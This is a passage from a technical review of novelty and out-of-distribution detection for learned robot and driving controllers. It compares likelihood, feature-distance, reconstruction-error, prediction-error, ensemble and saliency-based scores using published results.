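Other corrections keep the likelihood but subtract the part that has nothing to do with the content of the image. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide an image into background and meaningful content. In the clothing and digit images, they found that the likelihood depended mostly on the number of black background pixels, and digits have more of these. They therefore trained a second model on images in which they had replaced a random share of the pixels, typically 10–20%. The damage destroys the shapes but keeps the general statistics. Their score compares the two models,

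LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p₀ is the model of the damaged images and a low value indicates novelty. The background contributes about equally to both terms and cancels out.

The AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for models trained on clothing and tested on digits, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. On a harder and more realistic task, recognising DNA from types of bacteria discovered after the training data ended, it rose only from 0.626 to 0.755. The Mahalanobis distance, computed on a classifier's features, reached 0.942 for clothing against digits but just 0.525 on the bacteria, barely better than chance. Ren and colleagues suggest that the new bacteria were too closely related to the known ones. They also tuned their method on other novel data, which the designers of a robot may not have.

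Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the failure to simplicity in general. They took images of random noise and made them progressively simpler by averaging larger and larger blocks of pixels, and the likelihood rose at every step. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the likelihood and the size of the image after lossless compression was stronger than −0.9. A file compressor would have detected novel images about as well as the neural network. Their correction subtracts the compressed size L(x), in bits per dimension, from the usual score:

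S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

An image that is simple but unlike the training data compresses to very few bits, so the correction subtracts little and the image's score stays high. The table gives AUROCs for two models trained on CIFAR-10, before and after the correction.

| Novel images | Glow, likelihood only | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood only | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
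| Single-colour images | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Varied photographs (TinyImageNet) | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| Similar photographs (CIFAR-100) | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |

The correction works almost perfectly on images that are much simpler than the training data. It helps much less on photographs of similar complexity but different content, and in one case it makes the result worse.

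*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) later tested both corrections in the two directions of the problem, using the clothing and digit datasets. They performed notably worse in the ordinary direction, where the novel images already have a lower likelihood and need no correction. Adjusting the strength of the complexity term improved results in one direction but worsened them in the other. A robot's designer cannot know in advance whether the next novelty will be simpler than the training data, like fog, or more complex, like a crowded street market.

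Combining several models has not reliably solved the problem either. One score combines the likelihoods of an ensemble with a penalty for their disagreement. It worked well for its inventors, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the results, and Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.221 for it when distinguishing images of clothing from images of digits. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have the same bias. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that an image's complexity strongly affects their likelihoods. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still describes the likelihood of a deep generative model as an unreliable indicator of novelty, and notes that researchers have turned to the models' internal representations instead.

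### Distances in learned features

Many current detectors measure distances between image features instead of modelling pixels. A network pretrained on a very large collection of pictures extracts the features. The engineer runs the controller's training images through this network once and stores the resulting vectors, each perhaps 512 numbers long. While the robot is operating, the detector computes a vector for each new frame and scores the frame by its k-NN or Mahalanobis distance from the stored vectors. With vectors of that length, each k-NN comparison involves about 1/77 as many numbers as it would on small raw images.

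An image-language model such as OpenAI's CLIP learns from pictures and their captions to place images and text in the same feature space. A detector can therefore also score a frame by how close it is to a written description of normal conditions, such as "a dry road in daylight".

Ruff and colleagues pointed out that semantic features are hard to learn without labels. Pretraining helps because the labels or captions come from elsewhere. However, the distances then measure how an image differs from the controller's training data in the pretrained network's features, which may not be the ones the controller uses. If the network has learned to ignore lighting in order to recognise objects, the detector may rate a night road as familiar even though the controller cannot steer on it.

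The choice of features matters at least as much as the formula for the score. In *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation*, Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues (2022) trained a network without labels by treating every training image as its own class, so the network had to learn what distinguishes one image from another. In a benchmark that treats one CIFAR-10 class as normal and the other nine as novel, a Mahalanobis score on such features reached an average AUROC of 0.746, and their newer score reached 0.774. A conventional one-class SVM and Deep SVDD both reached 0.648. Deep SVDD also learns features, but it is trained to pull all normal images together, which may lead the network to discard details that would reveal a novel one.

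One score uses a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a Gaussian on the surface of a sphere. The network scales every feature vector v to length 1, and the density is proportional to exp(κ μᵀv), where μ is the average direction of the training vectors and κ measures how tightly they cluster around it. Ranking images by this density is the same as ranking them by the angle between v and μ.

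Ranjbar and colleagues also tested the detector on real driving. They trained it on 12,454 images of clear daytime roads from BDD100K, a collection of American driving footage, and compared it with an autoencoder, which scores images by reconstruction error.

| Novel condition | Learned features, AUROC | Autoencoder, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.804 | 0.780 |
| Rain in daytime | 0.757 | 0.612 |
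| Dusk or dawn | 0.690 | 0.640 |

These figures are far below the near-perfect ones on clothing and digits. Novel images taken at dusk or dawn scored lower than clear daytime images in about 31% of comparisons. Some of the errors come from incorrect labels, since the researchers found "rainy" images that look dry and a daytime image labelled as night. But the conditions also blend into one another, which no benchmark with separate classes reproduces.

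In another test, pedestrians were the novelty, and every image containing one was removed from the training data. The AUROC was 0.726, so the detector would miss many pedestrians at any threshold with a tolerable false alarm rate. It rose to 0.792 when the detector also received neighbouring frames and the driver's actions, probably because people drive differently near pedestrians. A human was driving in those recordings, but in an automated car the actions would come from the learned controller. If the controller failed to slow down for a pedestrian, the detector would lose that clue when it was needed.

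## Scores based on reconstruction and prediction error

A detector can also use prediction error as its score. It learns to predict something about normal inputs, and a large error on a new input suggests novelty. Most such detectors predict the input itself. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code alone. The code is too short to hold every detail, so the network has to rely on regularities in its training images, such as lane markings running towards the horizon. It should do badly on an image that lacks them.

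The idea of using reconstruction error to detect novelty is about thirty years old. In *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995) trained a network to rebuild positive examples of a concept, and classed new examples as negative if it rebuilt them inaccurately. They compared this system, Hippo, with C4.5, a program that learns decision trees from both positive and negative examples. In *A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction*, Petsche, Marcantonio and colleagues (1995) trained a similar network on spectra from a healthy electric motor. In laboratory tests, the network's reconstruction error was small for healthy motors and larger for a motor with a fault.

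### From the input to the score

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder g turns an input x of n numbers into a code z of d numbers, where d is much smaller than n. The decoder h turns the code back into a full-sized input, x̂ = h(g(x)). The usual score is the mean squared error,

S(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)².

Training adjusts both parts to minimize this error on the training set. The detector then needs only one pass through the network for each new frame and does not have to store the training images.

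Principal component analysis (PCA) is the linear case. It finds the d directions in which the training data vary most and makes them the columns of a matrix V. After subtracting the mean of the data, it computes the code as z = xV and the rebuilt input as x̂ = xVVᵀ.

Suppose the training data are points on the line y = x, centred on the origin, and the code is a single number. PCA picks the direction (1, 1)/√2, so both coordinates of the rebuilt point equal (x + y)/2. The point (3, 3) is rebuilt exactly, with no error. The point (4, 2) is rebuilt as (3, 3), with an error of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and (3, −3) is rebuilt as (0, 0), with an error of (9 + 9)/2 = 9. PCA moves each point to the nearest point on the line, and the score depends only on the distance between the two.

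With images, the errors can also show where the novelty is. *Proximally Sensitive Error for Anomaly Detection and Feature Learning* (2022) gives the example of a PCA model fitted to pictures of intact capsules. Given a picture of a crushed capsule, the model reconstructs the normal parts correctly but not the crushed part, which stands out in a map of the errors.

### Zero error far from the training data

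The same example shows the method's main flaw. If the training points run from (−5, −5) to (5, 5), the point (300, 300) is about 417 away from the nearest one. A nearest-neighbour detector would flag this point, but PCA reconstructs it perfectly because it lies on the line.

Bouman and Heskes (2025) show in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that, with any PCA model, a point can move any distance along the directions the model keeps while its reconstruction error stays at zero. They prove the same for a fully trained linear autoencoder, which keeps the same directions as PCA. A camera image cannot move infinitely far because pixel values have a maximum. But if the training images differ mainly in overall brightness, a linear model will also accurately reconstruct an image of a road that is much brighter than any of them.

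Nonlinear networks can behave similarly. Many use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Beyond the edge of the training data, the units may stop switching on or off, which makes the network linear there. Bouman and Heskes trained a small ReLU autoencoder on 100 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian. Well outside the data, they found an area with lower error than much of the region the data occupied. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, mostly avoided this problem. But when the data formed two clusters, the sigmoid network reconstructed some points in the gap between them better than many normal points.

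They also found the problem in an image autoencoder trained on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, with a code of two numbers. They picked a code well away from those of the training images and decoded it. The picture resembled none of the three digits, but the autoencoder reconstructed it with an error of 0.014. The lowest error on any training image was 8.47, so any threshold that accepts even one training image would also accept this picture.

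A camera is unlikely to take that exact picture. The effect also did not appear in every run. It depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and it sometimes vanished after one round of training and returned after the next. This makes the effect hard to rule out by testing, since an autoencoder can catch every novelty in a test set and still miss others. Bouman and Heskes advise users to search for these inputs before relying on a detector.

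### Similar shapes, plain scenes and fine texture

An autoencoder can also rebuild novel images well when they consist of familiar parts. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, repeated an experiment by Richter and Roy, whose autoencoder learned handwritten digits and then flagged letters. They then left the digits 2, 3 and 5 out of the training data. The autoencoder, which compressed 784 pixels to 50 numbers, still flagged all 100 letters in the test but accepted 83 of 100 images of the missing digits. The letters came from unusual printed fonts and looked different from handwriting, whereas a handwritten 3 has mostly the same strokes as an 8.

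A smaller code can represent fewer unfamiliar combinations. When Rausch and colleagues reduced the code to seven numbers, one for each known digit, the number of unfamiliar digits missed fell from 83 to 57. When they also changed the other layers, it fell to 8, with 8 false alarms on 100 familiar digits. They chose this layout because it worked best on the task, so it may do worse on other novelties.

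They also tried ignoring the pixel errors and instead ran a digit classifier on both the original image and the rebuilt one, raising an alarm if the two predicted digits differed. This caught all 200 novel images but also flagged 20 of the 100 familiar ones. A similar check for a steering network could compare the angles it produces for the two images.

Squared error also depends on how much detail an image contains. Suppose an autoencoder reproduces only the average brightness of each small patch, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a patch of fog, half the pixels are at 0.49 and half at 0.51, so the error is 0.0001. In a patch of gravel, half are at 0.3 and half at 0.7, so the error is 0.04, or 400 times as large. A car trained on gravel roads in clear weather could then get a high novelty score on a familiar gravel road and a very low one in thick fog. Real autoencoders reproduce more than the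 average, but fine, irregular texture is still hard to fit into a short code.

*ARES* (2022) explains the problem with familiar inputs by noting that using squared error as the score amounts to assuming that the errors of all normal inputs follow the same Gaussian distribution. But some kinds of normal input are harder to rebuild than others, and the code usually indicates which kind an input is. A detector can therefore compare each error with those of normal inputs that have similar codes. The gravel road would then no longer stand out, although this does not help with a novel scene that the network rebuilds well.

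### The variational autoencoder

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a probability distribution instead of a single code. For each of the d numbers in the code it gives a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ, which together define a Gaussian q(z|x). The decoder rebuilds the image from a random sample of that Gaussian. Training minimises

E[−log p(x|z)] + KL[q(z|x) ‖ p(z)],

where p(z), the prior, is a standard Gaussian. The first term is the rebuilding error, averaged over samples of the code. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the code is from the prior. For these Gaussians it has the closed form

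KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²).

It is zero when every μⱼ is 0 and every σⱼ is 1. It grows as the mean moves away from zero and as σⱼ shrinks below 1, which narrows the encoder's distribution over the code.

Either term can be a novelty score, and the two can rank inputs in opposite orders. For example, a VAE for the points on the line y = x might have an encoder that outputs a mean of (x + y)/6 with a fixed standard deviation of 0.1, and a decoder that maps a code z to the point (3z, 3z). The table shows both scores, with the reconstruction error computed by decoding the mean code.

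| Input | Mean code | Rebuilt as | Squared error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), familiar | 1 | (3, 3) | 0 | 2.3 |
| (3, −3), off the line | 0 | (0, 0) | 9 | 1.8 |
| (300, 300), far along the line | 100 | (300, 300) | 0 | 5,001.8 |

The reconstruction error measures what the code leaves out, so it is high for the point off the line but low for the distant one. The KL divergence is high for the distant point, but because it depends only on the code, it makes (3, −3) look more familiar than a real training point.

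Using both terms catches both points here. But an image encoder is trained only on where to put familiar images, and it can put an unfamiliar one among them. Bouman and Heskes also found that distances and densities in the space of codes do not always reveal anomalies. A blank frame may be especially hard to detect, because it gives the encoder so little information that its code could stay close to the prior, and the decoder may also rebuild it easily. The sum of the two terms is an upper bound on −log p(x), so it approximates the density score that made house numbers look more familiar than the training photographs.

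Some VAEs also predict a variance for each pixel, so that errors count for less where the predicted variance is high. The resulting score is called the reconstruction probability. *Automated Antenna Testing Using Encoder-Decoder-based Anomaly Detection* (2021) describes a detector for sequences of thermal images that reverts to the plain error, because the reconstruction probability gave higher anomaly scores to data with high variance and favoured small patterns over large ones. A variance-weighted score by Amini and colleagues is one of the better-known detectors for end-to-end driving.

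### Random network distillation

The quantity to predict doesn't have to be the input. Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues published in 2019 as an aid to exploration in reinforcement learning, uses two networks. Engineers give the target network g random weights and never train it. They train the predictor network u to produce the same K outputs as the target on the training data. The score is the remaining difference,

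S(x) = (1/K) Σᵢ (uᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x))².

The target's outputs have no meaning in themselves, but they are useful because the predictor can learn them only from examples. Its outputs therefore won't necessarily match the target's on inputs far from those examples.

RND avoids the flaw at (300, 300) only because the networks are nonlinear. Suppose both were linear, with the target computing 2x − y and the predictor learning (x + y)/2. Both give t at every point (t, t), including the training points and (300, 300), so the error at (300, 300) is zero. At (3, −3), the target gives 9 and the predictor gives 0. A random nonlinear network rarely follows such a simple rule, so the predictor's outputs usually differ more from the target's as inputs become less familiar.

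A robot can apply RND to an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its observations, instead of to raw pixels. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), the target has three layers of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 units, followed by an output layer. The predictor has the same first three layers and two more after them, which presumably help it fit the target.

For years it was unclear what kind of uncertainty RND measures. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for infinitely wide networks, half the RND error with K outputs has the same probability distribution as the variance among K + 1 separately trained networks, so one target and one predictor can replace a whole ensemble. The formula for the variance includes the training inputs but not the correct outputs,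 which explains how a detector that never receives a steering angle can reproduce the disagreement between steering networks. The score therefore contains no information about how hard the right action is to learn.

The proof requires the target, predictor and ensemble members to have the same architecture, so it does not cover the robot version with the deeper predictor. Zanger and colleagues also tested networks of ordinary width, using 10 training points with three numbers each. The gap between the RND error and the ensemble variance shrank as the networks became wider. They leave open how closely the two agree in finite networks that learn their own features, as the networks in robots do.

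### Predicting the next observation

A detector can also learn how observations change over time. A model f receives the current observation xₜ and the action aₜ and predicts the next observation, and the score is the error

S = ‖xₜ₊₁ − f(xₜ, aₜ)‖².

Prediction error can reveal changes that a single image does not. If a robot arm with worn actuators moves 6 cm when commanded to move 10 cm, every camera image may look ordinary, but the arm is 4 cm from the position the model predicted. A frozen camera also produces errors as soon as the robot moves. The method's weakness is that some normal events, such as leaves moving in the wind, are unpredictable and keep the error high.

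Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, compared several such scores in a study that they presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025. They used a world model called DreamerV2, which summarises past observations as a history h and encodes each new image x as a code z. One of their scores decodes an image from the code that the model predicts and another from the code it computes after receiving the frame, then averages the differences between the pixels. Their preferred score compares the codes themselves. It raises an alarm when

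KL[p(z|h, x) ‖ p(z|h)] > KL[p(z|h, x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[p(z|h, x) ‖ p(z|h₀, x)],

where h₀ is an empty history. The left side measures how much the new image changes the prediction. It resembles the KL score of a VAE, but the fixed prior has become a prediction that changes at every step. The right side measures how much the image helps when the model has no history. In familiar conditions the history predicts the code well and the left side is the smaller one, so the designer does not have to set a threshold.

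The third method was RIQN, an ensemble of five networks that predicts each feature of the next observation. The agents trained in ordinary versions of video games and simulated robots before the rules or the images were changed. The table gives AUROCs for some of these changes.

| Change | KL score | Pixel difference | Ensemble (RIQN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: invisible cars | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 | 0.938 |
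| Seaquest: different gravity | 0.949 | 0.882 | 0.390 |
| Boxing: one-armed boxer | 0.708 | 0.605 | 0.505 |
| Cart and pole: mild noise | 0.853 | 0.600 | at least 0.99 |
| Humanoid: heavy noise | at least 0.99 | 0.372 | 0.982 |
| Four-legged robot: mild change in damping | 0.512 | 0.448 | 0.426 |

The KL score performed best overall, with false alarm rates of 1% or less in every unchanged environment, compared with averages of 28% to 31% for the ensemble. But it was little better than chance at detecting the change in damping, the kind of mechanical change that next-observation prediction should reveal. The pixel difference did worst under heavy noise, where it was lower for the noisy humanoid than for the normal one in most comparisons, wrongly marking the noisy one as less novel. Zollicoffer and colleagues note that pixel errors are a poor measure of meaningful differences between images.

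A world model that trains alongside a controller also gets data only from the places the controller visits. In one small maze, an agent that always walked from left to right never saw the back of a door. The KL score later flagged the back of the door as novel, although the door had not changed. When the agent trained from both sides, accuracy in this test rose from 49% to 91%.

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *PATCH*, tested some of these scores on two real robot arms, one folding a towel and the other placing a cup on a rack. They collected 400 short recordings, split equally among clean runs, clutter away from the arm's path, brief obstructions, and obstacles that stayed in the way, which were the only cases that should trigger an alarm.

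| Score | False alarms, clean run | False alarms, clutter | False alarms, brief obstruction | Lasting obstacles detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to clusters of training images | 1% | 78% | 90% | 99% |
| RND, including the planned actions | 2% | 8% | 20% | 32% |
| Prediction error near the arm's path | 5% | 5% | 31% | 94% |
| PATCH, the complete system | 5% | 4% | 7% | 97% |

RND missed about two-thirds of the obstacles. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a score measuring confidence in the actions can stay steady when an obstacle enters the arm's path. The distance score uses PCA only to compress image features, without reconstructing them. It caught nearly every obstacle but also raised an alarm for most of the harmless clutter, which was just as novel by that measure.

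The prediction score is the error in forecasting a pretrained network's image features from the robot's state and planned actions. It includes errors only where the arm is about to move, so clutter elsewhere has little effect. The complete system also discounts changes that the arm causes and waits for an error to persist, which reduced false alarms caused by brief obstructions from 31% to 7%. These results favour the researchers' own method, and the researchers compared each score at only one threshold.

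## Scores taken from the controller's own network

A detector that receives only images can react as strongly to a new billboard as to a missing road. The billboard may change more pixels, but a steering network that relies on lane markings will produce nearly the same angle with or without it. Some methods therefore take the novelty score from the controller's own computation, or from networks trained for the same task. An unfamiliar input should then raise the score only if it affects the action.

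### Output confidence

A classifier already produces a kind of confidence. Its last layer computes a number zᵢ, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The simplest novelty score is 1 minus the highest of these probabilities. The energy score uses the same logits without normalising them,

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

and a higher energy indicates novelty.

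Suppose a network chooses between steering left, going straight and steering right. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.67 and an energy of −2.4. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but an energy of −12.4. The energy therefore keeps some information that softmax discards about how strongly the image activates the network.

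Both scores can make a novel input look familiar. The probabilities must add up to 1 over the known classes, so the network cannot assign probability to "none of these". ReLU networks also tend to become linear far from the training data, where the logits can keep growing with distance. If logits of 2, 1 and 0 grow fivefold, the top probability rises to 0.99 and the energy drops to −10.0.

DAVE-2 outputs a single steering angle, so it provides neither score. An engineer could divide the steering range into intervals and train the network to output one of them, much as some vision-language-action models for robot arms output movements from a fixed list.

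### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble works with any kind of output. Engineers train N networks on the same task, usually from different random starting weights, and run all of them on each new image. If network n outputs the angle fₙ(x) and the average angle is f̄(x), the score is the variance

S(x) = (1/N) Σₙ (fₙ(x) − f̄(x))².

On a familiar bend, five networks might output steering angles of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 degrees. On an unfamiliar image, they might output −9, −2, 4, 6 and 11 degrees. The average is 2 degrees in both cases, but the variance rises from 0.02 to 47.6. Training pushes the networks towards the same answer on the recorded images but does not force them to agree on other images.

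The networks don't have to disagree, though. If they have all learned to steer towards bright edges, they may all steer towards a flashlight. Their disagreement may not be specific to the task either, because in the infinitely wide networks that Zanger and colleagues analysed, it does not depend on the correct outputs.

Monte Carlo dropout produces the variance from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units on each pass, and engineers normally disable it once training ends. Here they leave it on and run the same image through the network many times, so each pass uses a slightly different network. This avoids training and storing several models, but the car still needs N passes per frame. The dropout rate also affects the driving. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty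 Quantification*, tried several rates on DAVE-2 and discarded the models with the highest rates because those models could not complete a lap.

### Lack of data and noise

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the situation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) gives the example of a pedestrian who may turn left or right. Even unlimited recordings of pedestrians would not always reveal which way a pedestrian will go.

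An ensemble can separate the two if each network outputs a mean μₙ and a variance σₙ² instead of a single angle. The total variance is then

(1/N) Σₙ σₙ² + (1/N) Σₙ (μₙ − μ̄)²,

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The first term estimates the noise and the second measures the disagreement between the networks. Suppose that half the recorded drivers steered 20 degrees left at a fork and half steered 20 degrees right. After enough training, every network outputs a mean of 0 and a variance of 400, so the first term is 400 and the second is zero. The fork is not novel, and a detector that uses only disagreement stays silent, although a car that follows the average will drive between the two roads.

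Novelty detection needs a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the training data, separate from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the situation itself. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) notes that OOD detectors for robots typically do not distinguish between the two. Softmax confidence also mixes them, since a top probability of 0.5 could come from a familiar fork in the road or from an image unlike anything in the training data.

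Evidential networks estimate both types of uncertainty in a single pass, which is an advantage on a small onboard computer. For steering, such a network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a distribution over possible means and variances. The predicted angle is γ, the noise is β/(α − 1), and the uncertainty from lack of data is β/(ν(α − 1)). ν acts as a count of imaginary observations that support the angle. With α = 11 and β = 20, the noise is 2, and the uncertainty from lack of data is 0.04 if ν is 50 but 4 if ν is 0.5. However, ν is itself a learned output, so if training includes only familiar images, nothing guarantees that ν will be lower for unfamiliar ones.

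### A robot that avoids uncertain movements

Lütjens and colleagues used both an ensemble and dropout to help a simulated robot avoid a moving pedestrian. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) had combined the same two techniques, and their system extends that work to moving obstacles. The robot considers a set of short, straight movements. For each one, five networks predict the probability of a collision from the pedestrian's recent positions and velocities. Each network runs 20 times with different units switched off, which gives 100 predictions per movement. Computing the 100 predictions took 32 milliseconds on average on a modest cloud computer.

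The robot then makes the movement with the lowest cost,

λᵥ Var(P) + λ_c E(P) + λ_g t,

where E(P) and Var(P) are the mean and variance of the predicted collision probabilities and t is the estimated time to the goal. There is no threshold and no separate fallback. Lütjens and colleagues object to switching between controllers because the two may have incompatible plans. If the learned controller plans to pass a pedestrian on the left and the backup plans to pass on the right, a blend of the two could hit her.

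A later version of the paper gives final weights of λᵥ = 200, λ_c = 25 and λ_g = 2. If half the predictions for a movement are 0 and half are 1, its penalty is 200 × 0.25 + 25 × 0.5 = 62.5 before adding the time term. The penalty is only 25 if every network predicts a collision. These weights therefore make the robot avoid extreme uncertainty more strongly than a predicted crash, which is sensible only while it can choose a movement that avoids both.

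The researchers trained the robot with perfect observations of cooperative pedestrians, then degraded the observations. The variance, summed over all the movements, averaged 0.363 in the training conditions. It rose to 0.820 with random noise in the measurements, 1.37 with the pedestrian's velocity hidden, 1.93 with a fifth of the observations missing and 2.41 with the position hidden. With the variance term, the robot had fewer collisions in three of these conditions than it did without the term. With missing observations, the collision rates were similar, but the robot took longer to reach the goal without the term.

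These tests simulate faulty sensors. When the researchers instead changed the pedestrian's behaviour from cooperative to uncooperative, the uncertainty did not rise significantly. They suggest that the new behaviour may not have been novel to the networks, because cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines when they are far away. They also suggest that dropout may have underestimated the uncertainty. The experiment is therefore evidence of more cautious behaviour around a badly observed pedestrian, but not around one who behaves in an unfamiliar way.

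### Uncertainty far from the training data

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, had already argued that ensembles, dropout and bootstrapping (training each network on a different random sample of the data) "may not efficiently provide accurate uncertainty estimates" on inputs very different from the training data. They used a separate autoencoder instead.

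Grewal and colleagues later compared the two approaches in the driving simulator that Stocco and Calzana used. Their test contained 265 failures from three sources: extreme changes in weather and light, milder weather, and faulty copies of the steering network driving in sunshine. They gave each method its best-performing threshold and looked for alarms one, two and three seconds before each failure. The table gives averages over these three intervals. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

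| Score | Extreme conditions: precision / detection rate | Milder weather: precision / detection rate | Faulty networks: precision / detection rate | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 42% / 100% | 91% / 89% | 100% / 92% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 91% / 90% | 98% / 93% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 22% / 96% | 26% / 83% | 63% / 95% | 13.6 ms |
| Autoencoder (SelfOracle) | 72% / 95% | 44% / 84% | 65% / 57% | 12.8 ms |

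The ensembles did best overall, which counts against a general version of Richter and Roy's claim. But the extreme conditions are the closest match to what they described, and there the small ensemble had lower precision than the autoencoder. Removing the false alarms took more networks, so their word "efficiently" still seems right. Fifty copies of DAVE-2 are practical because each takes up less than 5 MB, but fifty copies of a large modern robot model would not be. Dropout had the lowest precision in all three tests, and increasing the number of passes from 32 to 128 did not improve it.

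The result for faulty networks is harder to interpret. SelfOracle missed many of these failures, as expected when the weather is normal and the fault is in the controller. However, Grewal and colleagues trained new networks to score existing recordings, so the disagreement apparently did not come from the network that had failed. The new networks may have disagreed only because the faulty one had steered the car into an unusual position.

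Two studies add some evidence from other tasks. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) sorted 113,000 simulated drives by dropout uncertainty. The failure rate rose from 1.01% in the least uncertain tenth to 14.96% in the most uncertain tenth. The maps were new to the controller, but they came from a validation set and so probably resembled the training maps. The result is therefore weak evidence about very unfamiliar inputs. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) reports that, over part of the range it studied, softmax scores, dropout and ensembles led to similar decisions about when a robot should act or defer. The choice of threshold affected those decisions much more.

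### Detecting novelty in the saliency map

A detector can also use the controller's network to filter the image before looking for novelty. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019) does this with a saliency map, an image that is bright where the pixels contribute most to the steering angle. VisualBackProp computes the map by combining the activity of the network's deep layers, which is more relevant to the decision, with that of its early layers, which locates features more precisely. On a normal road, the map highlights features such as the lane edges and should not show the shape of a cloud.

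An autoencoder with hidden layers of 64, 16 and 64 units then rebuilds the map, which has 60 by 160 pixels. Instead of squared error, Chen and colleagues compare the two versions by structural similarity (SSIM). For two small patches x and y, this is

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)),

where μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance between the patches, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1. In one example, adding noise to a photograph and making it brighter caused almost the same squared error, 91.7 and 90.6. The SSIM was 0.64 for the noisy version and 0.98 for the brighter one.

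They trained the system on Udacity's recordings of real roads in California and tested it on 500 held-out images and 500 images from a model car on an indoor track. The average SSIM was about 0.7 for the held-out images and almost 0 for the indoor ones, and the detector flagged every indoor image. An autoencoder that used raw images and squared error separated the two sets much less clearly. Noise added to familiar images was harder to detect, partly because the lane markings were still visible.

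Chen and colleagues' next system, described in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2020), predicts the steering error directly. A second network receives the saliency map and ten numbers from near the end of the steering network, and learns to output |y − p(x)|, the difference between the human's angle y and the predicted angle p(x). The steering network makes few large errors on its training images, so they create more by changing every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the error. In their example, a change too small to see moved the predicted angle from a correct 0 degrees to 26 degrees.

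After the researchers trained this detector on driving data from the company Comma.ai, it flagged every image from Udacity and the indoor track. A variational autoencoder applied to saliency maps flagged only 5% of the indoor images. As the researchers made images brighter, the new score rose with the steering error, while the autoencoders' scores did not. The detector also caught deliberately altered images, but its training had included the same type of alteration. Because it learns from measured errors and artificial failures, it is closer to a supervised failure predictor than to a strict novelty detector.

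Neither study tested the main promise of the approach, which is that changes such as a new billboard or different clouds won't set off the alarm. Saliency maps can also hide a real danger. If the steering network ignores a pedestrian, she will be missing from the map and the detector won't flag her. ThirdEye, a different detector based on the steering network's attention maps, caught 88% of failures in the comparison by Grewal and colleagues, but only 24% of its alarms were correct.

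### Replacing a novel image with familiar ones

In *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) consider a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is new to the robot but harmless, so they ask what the unfamiliar image could correspond to in the training data and whether the answer affects the risk of a collision.

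A VAE trained on familiar images encodes the new image x* as a distribution over codes z. The system draws several codes and decodes each into an image x that resembles the training data. It then passes these images through a network that predicts the time to a collision for a planned series of actions A. The whole calculation approximates

p(y|x*, A) = ∫∫∫ p(y|x, A, w) p(w|D) p(x|z) p(z|x*) dw dx dz,

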